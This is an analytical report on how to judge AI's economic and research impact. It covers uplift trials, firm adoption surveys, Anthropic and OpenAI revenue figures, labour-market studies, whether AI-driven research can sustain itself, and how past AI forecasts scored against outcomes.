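Forecasters call trials of people working with AI out of date, and sceptics reply that they are the only controlled evidence available. Both have a point, but how quickly a result goes out of date depends on how fast AI is improving, which is part of what they disagree about. Someone who expects slow progress can keep using a 2025 trial for years, while someone who expects rapid progress will discard it within months, so each can keep their original view.

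Some evidence suggests that the benefit grows with better models. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted the programming assistant Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gains levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Early users of GitHub's autocomplete, whose underlying model stayed the same, saw no such rise. But in another study, He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of growing use at their company. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

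Repeating one protocol on successive models would answer both complaints. One version would randomly assign people to work without AI, with an older model that stays the same in every round, or with the newest model. Everyone would do the same kinds of tasks, chosen by the researchers so that participants couldn't hold any back. The difference between the two AI groups would show what the newer model adds for people with similar experience of AI. This comparison would remain useful even if hardly anyone agreed to work without AI, because people might accept an older model more readily than none. The older model would have to be one that no company could withdraw, such as one the researchers can download and run themselves.

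METR is considering several parts of this design, including fixed tasks, shorter and better-paid experiments, and assigning people rather than tasks to a condition. It warns that assigning people would make effects harder to detect and put off more of the developers who dislike working without AI. Shadow evaluations can also be repeated. New papers may be easier or harder than the old ones, so researchers should also run an older agent on each new paper.

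Each trial in such a series would have to be larger than METR's first. With two trials of that size, researchers could be reasonably sure that AI's effect on working time had changed only if it changed by about 25% or more. Halving the uncertainty of each trial would take about four times as many tasks, or nearly 1,000. At two hours a task and $150 an hour, that is roughly $300,000 in pay per round. Before each round, both groups could write down the uplift they expect, so that neither could dismiss the result just because a newer model had come out.

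## Adoption, revenue, jobs and AI research inside the laboratories

The trials and field studies mostly concern programmers. National surveys, company accounts and payroll records cover far more of the economy, and they show what people do with AI when researchers aren't assigning the tasks. But firms choose whether to use AI, so these records rarely show what AI caused. Some have also been checked much more thoroughly than others.

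### How many firms use AI

The main official data on AI adoption come from a US Census Bureau survey that regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share that had at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. The trade site TechInformed gives a little over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

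Charts of this series can mislead because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about AI in any business function. The new wording almost doubled the share of firms that said yes. Poleg publishes the series with a visible break and warns readers not to mistake the jump for growth in adoption. With the wording held constant, the share has risen by about three percentage points in half a year.

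The adoption rate also depends on whether we count firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI. In retail, around 14% of firms did in May, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

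Among adopters, 57% use AI in three business functions or fewer. The headline adoption figure doesn't measure how extensively firms use AI. A firm where one manager summarises reports with a chatbot and a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around agents both count as adopters.

Firms have become quite good at predicting their own AI adoption. In late 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025 just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and about 21% were. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that plans and actual use also matched closely in the first half of 2025, when about 9% had planned to use AI under the old wording. Between December and May, the share expecting to use AI six months later never exceeded 23%, so firms don't expect a surge by the end of 2026.

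Surveys of managers show a similar pattern in profits. In August 2026 the consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own estimates, and few companies can separate AI's effect on profit from everything else that affected it that year. Because the 37% includes companies reporting any effect, it also wouldn't change if their small gains became large ones.

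### Revenue has grown much faster

In October 2026 Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing, publishing detailed accounts for the first time. US rules require an independent audit of the annual accounts in such a filing, but not of the half-year ones. OpenAI is still private, and its figures mostly reach the public through people who have seen its investor presentations. The table's Anthropic figures come from the filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and its OpenAI figures come from press reports. "Annualised" revenue is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year.

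| Company and period | Revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | Annual accounts, which need an audit |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Annual accounts, which need an audit |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, which need an audit |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Half-year accounts, which don't |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Reported by the company |
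| Anthropic, annualised, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | Reported by the company |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, annualised, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Press report |

The last two rows come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Two conflicting reports from that autumn show that figures from unnamed sources can be unreliable. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. But OpenAI told its investors that same month that the figure was about $50 billion, according to the Russian outlet iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Either the first report was about 40% too high or its sources were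 counting something else.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue totals also aren't directly comparable. When a cloud provider such as Amazon sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some cloud sales. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. If the cloud providers kept a fifth of those sales, counting only Anthropic's share would lower its revenue by about 10%, still leaving it well ahead of OpenAI.

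Growth has slowed at both companies. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, although 47% a quarter is still nearly fivefold a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue didn't change between the end of September and the end of November, and its quarterly performance was almost 20% below its projections. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he thought the apparent acceleration in industry revenue came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, and that Anthropic's growth might then fall to the industry's rate.

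Some of the money also goes back to the companies that invested it. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on cloud computing with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. This doesn't make the sales fictitious, but if a few technology companies became less enthusiastic, Anthropic's revenue would suffer far more than the number of its customers suggests.

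### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use American payroll records to compare jobs that AI could largely do with jobs it could not. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, reports no general loss of jobs, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that AI chatbots had not measurably changed earnings or hours in any of eleven exposed occupations in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in late 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots were already common at work, and users said they saved about 3% of their time. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than a percent or two on either earnings or hours.

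Both results can be right. Hiring fewer beginners doesn't change the pay or hours of a firm's existing staff, so the effect would appear in the American comparison but hardly at all in the Danish one. The Danish surveys also ended before agents became useful, and Danish firms may adjust differently. But the American gap could have causes besides AI. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose, which would hit young programmers first. The payroll study allows for shocks that affect a whole firm, but it can't easily rule out changes that affect only the beginners in one occupation.

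Executives report even smaller effects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Yotzov and others of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had affected neither productivity nor employment at their firm over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Because they expected output per worker to grow faster than output, their forecasts imply that employment would fall by about 0.6%. That is a far smaller change than the fast-progress forecasters expect, and firms could achieve much of it by not replacing people who leave.

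### Why both groups can cite the same record

Revenue and adoption measure different things. In the year to September 2026, the number of customers that had paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Meanwhile, the Census share rose by a few points. A large part of the growth therefore came from firms that already used AI and began to spend far more on it, which a yes-or-no question about adoption does not capture.

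The two companies' combined annualised revenue is only about $130 billion, or some 0.4% of the size of the American economy, and many of their customers are abroad. Even if customers got back three times what they paid, economists would struggle to see the gain in national statistics. But the rate of growth supports the forecasters. Anthropic's revenue grew more than ninefold in 2024 and nearly twelvefold in 2025. Two more years of tenfold growth would take it from $81 billion to about $8 trillion, roughly a quarter of the American economy. Unless growth slows a great deal within two years, the economy will change radically.

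Forecasters who expect fast progress treat revenue as a leading indicator. They reason that firms renew and expand a $100,000 contract only if they think they are getting something for it, and that output should rise once those firms have reorganised their work. Official output statistics also miss much of the value people get from free services. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, or 8.5% of weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, more than a billion of whom pay nothing.

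A sceptic about AI's effects sees revenue first as a cost to customers. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by the amount of text the models process, so an agent that needs five attempts at a task brings in more revenue than one that needs a single attempt. Programmers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and managers who approve the bills may be making the same mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that buying a tool is an early stage of change, and that the slow stages come later.

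The two groups mostly accept the same figures but disagree about AI's effect, especially how long output takes to follow spending. Flat output in 2026 is weak evidence, because more than nine in ten of Anthropic's large customers passed $100,000 in spending only in the last year. If gains take two years to appear, hardly any of these firms would show them yet. A better test would follow the 950 or so customers that were already spending that much in September 2025. These early customers were probably better run to begin with, so the test should compare how much they and similar firms improve, rather than how well they do. If AI raises output within two years, the early customers should be improving faster by late 2027. If they aren't, a forecaster who expects an economic transformation by 2030 would need to explain why.

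### How much AI research AI already does

Data on adoption, revenue and jobs matter little to someone who expects AI to speed up its own development, because that could happen inside a few companies while most firms stay as they are. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development and that only evidence from inside the companies can, but those companies choose which evidence to publish.

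Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* adds that the share was under 5% before the first release of Claude Code, and that the average engineer now produces about eight times as much code. This may lead to little more finished software, since Demirer and colleagues found that agents multiplied lines of code but barely raised releases. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

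The newer claim that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development is more relevant. It is also self-reported, and Claude models did the rating. Even if the work that Claude leads took no time, by Amdahl's law research would become only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). Claude also helps with the rest, so the true gain could be larger, but the 26% alone is no reason to expect a doubling. Anthropic itself finds that there has been no sustained doubling of speed. METR's November estimate of roughly a doubling is somewhat higher, but its range is too wide to clearly contradict Anthropic's finding.

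A chart published by OpenAI and reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days that would be $150,000 a year, as much as many engineers earn. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth a lot. But the chart measures an input to research, which would rise just as fast if researchers were wasting the money.

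In September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam assessed output by looking at how OpenAI's agents did on the company's real research tasks, and judged that their results had not improved. OpenAI's later figures weaken that conclusion, since its agents' success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. Naam could still point out that a skilled researcher would complete nearly all of these tasks, and that OpenAI chose both the tasks and the scoring.

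Outside tests have shown weaker results. METR gave six models the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each further 1% speedup had taken roughly 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. Each model could spend up to $10,000, enough to pay people for about four 1% speedups, but the models made only small contributions.

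*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that can do only the easier research to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. The harvest speeds up at first because there are many low apples. So we would expect a burst of progress after a laboratory adopts agents, even if they never learn to do the harder research.

### Does the feedback loop sustain itself?

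Cunningham and eight other economists ask what it would take for AI to keep accelerating its own progress without a company adding more researchers and chips. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, progress slows down even when research is fully automated, as in the "fizzle" model from the CSET workshop.

Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

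They estimate the return to research at 1, meaning that 1% more research eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last number comes from Epoch's Capabilities Index, on which a 1% gain in efficiency is worth about 0.065 points. Nobody has properly measured the middle number, which is how much each additional point on the index raises research productivity. It would have to be more than about 15% (1 divided by 0.065) for the product of the three numbers to exceed 1.

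To estimate the gain per point, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Sonnet was released, no study had clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a ninefold gain.

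A loop of this strength still amplifies progress. Suppose a laboratory permanently raises its research effort by 10%. Its algorithms eventually become 10% more efficient, the better models add another 5.5% to research effort, the next round adds about 3%, and so on. The total gain levels off at about 24%. At 15% a point, each round would add as much as the one before, and the total would keep growing.

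The researchers call their calculation rough, and its result depends heavily on disputed numbers. They cite a newer estimate that the efficiency of algorithms grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. They also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, also self-reported. The table applies the same formula to both pairs of estimates, with research inputs still tripling each year, and a result above 1 means that the loop sustains itself.

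| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | If AI doubled researchers' productivity | If AI quadrupled it |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Tenfold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

One of the four combinations is already past the threshold, but it uses the highest estimate of both inputs. Research also requires more than people's time, so a fourfold gain for engineers produces less than a fourfold gain for research. On this evidence, Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop wasn't sustaining itself in September 2026 seems right to me, though I'm only moderately confident in it.

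The calculation is less reassuring about 2027, because the 9% is an average over a period in which the gains were growing. For example, if AI had made researchers 1.4 times as productive by the halfway point, each of the last eight points would have been worth about 14%. However, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit produces less progress than the calculation assumes, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

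Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities from broad ones. The loop requires only a narrow one, skill at improving algorithms. AI could therefore speed up in programming, mathematics and its own development while it improves slowly at work where results are hard to check. Kokotajlo's team would then be right about AI research while Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the economy, at least for a while. Cunningham and colleagues think this uneven progress is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, though they allow that a narrow system might discover a method that lets later systems learn almost anything quickly.

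Revenue also supports the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because it pays for chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes self-improving AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of computing. If poor returns led customers to stop increasing their spending, laboratories would have less to spend on experiments, and doubts about AI's economic effects would become a reason to expect slower progress.

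### What outsiders would need to see

The capability curve alone doesn't show whether AI improvement can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this process like an epidemic and describes it by how many further improvements of the same size each improvement leads to. That number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be very fast while the number is below 1, for instance because a company has bought many chips. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is compatible with a number above or below 1.

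Cunningham and colleagues list information that laboratories could publish without giving away their methods. The most useful would be the computing power used to train each model since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving, and how research spending is split between staff, experiments, data and running AI agents. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its regular accounts will show some of its total spending, though probably not this split.

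A laboratory could estimate the missing middle number by randomly assigning some teams a new model and others its predecessor, then measuring how much research each group completes. To test the 15% threshold, it would compare two models one point apart, such as Opus 4.7 and 4.8. A 15% difference would be hard to detect with a few dozen teams, so it might be better to compare models five points apart and look for a doubling. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If they say that extra researchers would achieve little without extra computing power, better AI researchers will soon be limited by computing power too.

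Figures such as the 26% should come from a rater outside the company who uses the same written definition of "leading" in every report. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit outside evaluators, who could do this rating. The evaluators would also need permission to publish unflattering results and to say which evidence the company had withheld.

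## How forecasts of AI progress are scored, and who has been right

People usually interpret evidence on AI after they have seen it, so they can read most of it in more than one way. If they write down forecasts first, anyone can check later who came closer. Several groups have done this since 2022, and the dates for enough of their forecasts have passed to compare the results.

### How to score a forecast

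Every forecast question needs resolution criteria, a written rule that decides how it comes out. For "Will AI win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025?", the rule has to specify who marks the answers, how long the system gets and whether a company's own announcement is enough. Some rules depend on one person's judgment. One question in a 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, so forecasters have to predict his opinion as well as the technology. A rule can also become unusable. A survey at the end of 2024 included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for persuasion, and OpenAI removed that category the following April.

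Once a question has an answer, a scoring rule turns each probability into a number. The Brier score is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

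The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper scoring rules, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Suppose Priya thinks an event is 70% likely. If she says so, she can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Saying 50% or 90% would worsen it to 0.25, and saying 100% would worsen it to 0.30. The two rules differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit, so someone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen receives an infinite penalty that no later forecasts can offset.

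### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports forecasts that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made over four months. The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and the domain experts 8.6%.

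| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Logarithmic score | −3.77 | −2.45 |
| Brier score if AI had not won gold | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Logarithmic score if AI had not won gold | −0.02 | −0.09 |

The experts scored better than the superforecasters, though both groups did badly. Their logarithmic scores differ by 1.32, the logarithm of 3.7, which is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to a system winning gold. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, a probability of about 79%. If no system had won gold, the odds would have favoured the superforecasters by only 1.07 to 1, because both groups expected that outcome.

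The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports three more AI questions, each about the best score on one benchmark: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
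| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that figure is only right if the questions were independent, and they weren't. The same advance in language models raised scores on all four, so anyone who failed to foresee it was likely to miss them all. Together they probably provide more evidence than one independent question would, but much less than four would.

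The experts' advantage on AI disappears across the tournament as a whole, which also covered subjects such as weapons and climate technology. By 2025 the Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, well within what chance could produce. On climate, the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters and less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Different experts answered the questions in each field, but in both they expected faster change than the superforecasters did, so a general tendency to expect fast change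 could explain both the experts' accuracy on AI and their errors on climate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Both methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

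The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about the risks by 2100, including the risk from AI, were all close to zero. With only 38 questions and such small differences in skill, a modest correlation might not have shown up, and more of the questions can be scored in 2030. So far, neither people who fear AI nor people who don't can cite their record in this tournament as evidence for their views about 2100.

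### Forecasts by people who follow AI closely

The superforecasters in the tournament were generalists, so they may have paid too little attention to AI. That explanation doesn't apply to the 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest around the end of 2024. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

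| Question | When they forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, easier tiers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
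| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores much more accurately than the tournament's participants did, but they made one large error, on Cybench. The starting figures for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include results from OpenAI's o3 model, whose announcement raised the FrontierMath figure from 2% to 24%. Some forecasters had answered before they knew about o3.

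Revenue was the biggest surprise, because enthusiasts had underestimated sales by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure that was months out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same forecast growth rate to that figure would have given about $22 billion, which removes only two fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose nearly fivefold in a year.

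People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance. A likely reason, according to Epoch AI, is that people who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree about next year's benchmark scores. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mostly about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards it, and scoring benchmark forecasts can't resolve that.

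Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had been somewhat too optimistic about almost every benchmark and far too pessimistic about revenue, which she had expected to reach $17 billion. She noted that the usual view is the reverse, that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate usefulness. For December 2026 she forecast combined annualised revenue of $110 billion, with a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion. Anthropic's $81 billion at the end of October and OpenAI's roughly $50 billion together already exceed her central figure, so her forecast again seems too low, though by much less.

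Her other forecasts for 2026 show how hard it is to score predictions that aren't about a number. She gave an 80% chance that AI could organise a children's birthday party for about twenty guests, and a 20% chance that it could organise a typical wedding for a hundred. Nobody publishes results on either task. For her interim scoring in August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she delegated much of the work to Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, which saves time but relies on AI models to judge what AI can do.

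### Forecasts by the expert panel

LEAP, the panel of more than 300 experts, has been too cautious on both of its benchmark forecasts that we can already check.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

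A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five (33%). The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI could already do. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it is more likely than it first appears, because the problems change over time and, under the rule, a lower score on a later set won't cancel the 33%. Every new model and every new set is another chance of a high result.

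In the second forecast, the median expert predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. By May, a model had already reached 3.1 hours. Superforecasters (3.5 hours) and the public (3 hours) gave similar figures. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Going from there to 3.4 hours by the end of December takes one doubling about every seven months, so the experts had in effect forecast that progress would continue at the long-run pace METR has measured since 2019. People who expected the faster pace since 2024 to continue were closer.

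### How fast reality is moving compared with *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's team graded their own scenario in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress on their numerical predictions for 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The scenario's decisive year, 2027, runs from 21 to 33 months after its start in April 2025. They divided those figures by 0.65 to get 32 to 51 months, which moves that year's events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Because they also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, they moved the dates further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

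The 65% is an average of very different results.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | It reached 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion | It reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company would be worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| The leading company would be 3 to 9 months ahead | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
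| Agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable | They were |

The team's overall result depends a good deal on how they average the predictions. Grouping them by category first, as the team did, gives 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them are about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The team prefer the lower figures because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies buy. The result for time horizons depends on which forecast they use. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central path from their model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they originally published, which contained an error.

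Later in 2026 the team raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from no longer counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one on SWE-bench. They also recorded a clear miss, because they saw no sign that China's government had brought its AI companies together by the middle of 2026, as it does in the scenario.

The most important objection concerns uplift, how much AI speeds up AI research, because the rest of the forecast depends on it. A critic writing on Second Thoughts pointed out that the team itself estimated that uplift had grown at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo replied that they had misjudged the starting point. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the team predicted a rise from 1.20 to 1.50 but now thinks uplift rose from 1.05 to 1.25. Uplift would have gained 0.05 of the predicted 0.30 if measured from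 the old starting point, or 17%, but 0.20 if measured from the corrected one, or two thirds.

Kokotajlo's explanation is reasonable, but a lower starting point still means a delay. The team now think that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally believed it was in April, so reality was roughly eight months behind the scenario on its most important variable. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, they explained that they had made the original estimate before METR's trial found that AI slowed programmers down. Lifland adds that nobody observes uplift directly and that the figure is an educated guess. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. This is close to the scenario's 1.9-fold uplift for the end of 2026, but METR's baseline was Anthropic's pace before October 2025, while the scenario's is research without AI.

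Even a perfect score for 2025 would be weak evidence that a forecast is right about 2027. One reader on Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap after that, and the first can come true without the second. For example, the central path in the *AI 2027* team's model, which progress was matching in 2025, reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR measured the horizon at 3.1 hours in May, so it would have to double about every six weeks to get there. It has been doubling roughly every four months, and even if that pace has since doubled, the model's path will be far too steep.

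Kokotajlo's record goes back to 2021, when he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander calls it almost entirely right, though he is Kokotajlo's co-author and not a neutral judge. Two of the misses Alexander lists were events that came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 rather than 2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. The flood of AI propaganda that Kokotajlo predicted didn't arrive.

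### Dates that move

Nobody can score a forecast date for AGI until AGI arrives or the date passes, yet many people cite changes in these dates as if they were results. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, keeps a running median date, and each shift in it attracts attention. If the median moves ten years earlier, forecasters now think their previous dates were too late, and they could be wrong about that.

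In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, which was twenty months away. That date has passed. At the end of August 2026 he said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which was sixteen months away. Marcus (2026) complained in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk had essentially pushed back the date.

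Anthropic's official prediction, "powerful AI" by early 2027, can be checked much sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the result will favour a 6% forecast over a 50% forecast by 1.9 to 1, and if it does, the result will favour the 50% forecast by more than 8 to 1. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for naming a date at all, but wanted more precise wording and predictions for the years in between.

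### The sceptics' record

Gary Marcus publishes predictions every year and scores them himself. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) judged that all seven of his main predictions for 2024 had been "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for o3. A critic who scored the same seven at Marcus's request gave him 3.25. They disagreed, for example, about his prediction that 2024 would bring no "massive advance". Marcus had named GPT-5 as his yardstick, and it hadn't appeared. The critic thought the new reasoning models, o1 and o3, were a massive advance, and there were no resolution criteria to settle the disagreement.

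Marcus sorted his 25 predictions for 2025 by confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. He gave no count for the other eight. In one of those, he suggested that the valuations of the major AI companies could start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion.

Sixteen out of seventeen is a good record, but most of these predictions were that things would stay the same. Marcus expected models to keep making things up, agents to be unreliable, AI companies to make little or no profit and copyright lawsuits to continue. The 2022 tournament showed how hard it is to beat a forecast of no change. Such predictions also distinguish Marcus from his opponents only if the opponents expected something else, and *AI 2027* also described the agents of 2025 as unreliable. If Marcus had given unreliable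 agents a 97% chance and Kokotajlo had given them 90%, the outcome would favour Marcus by only 1.08 to 1.

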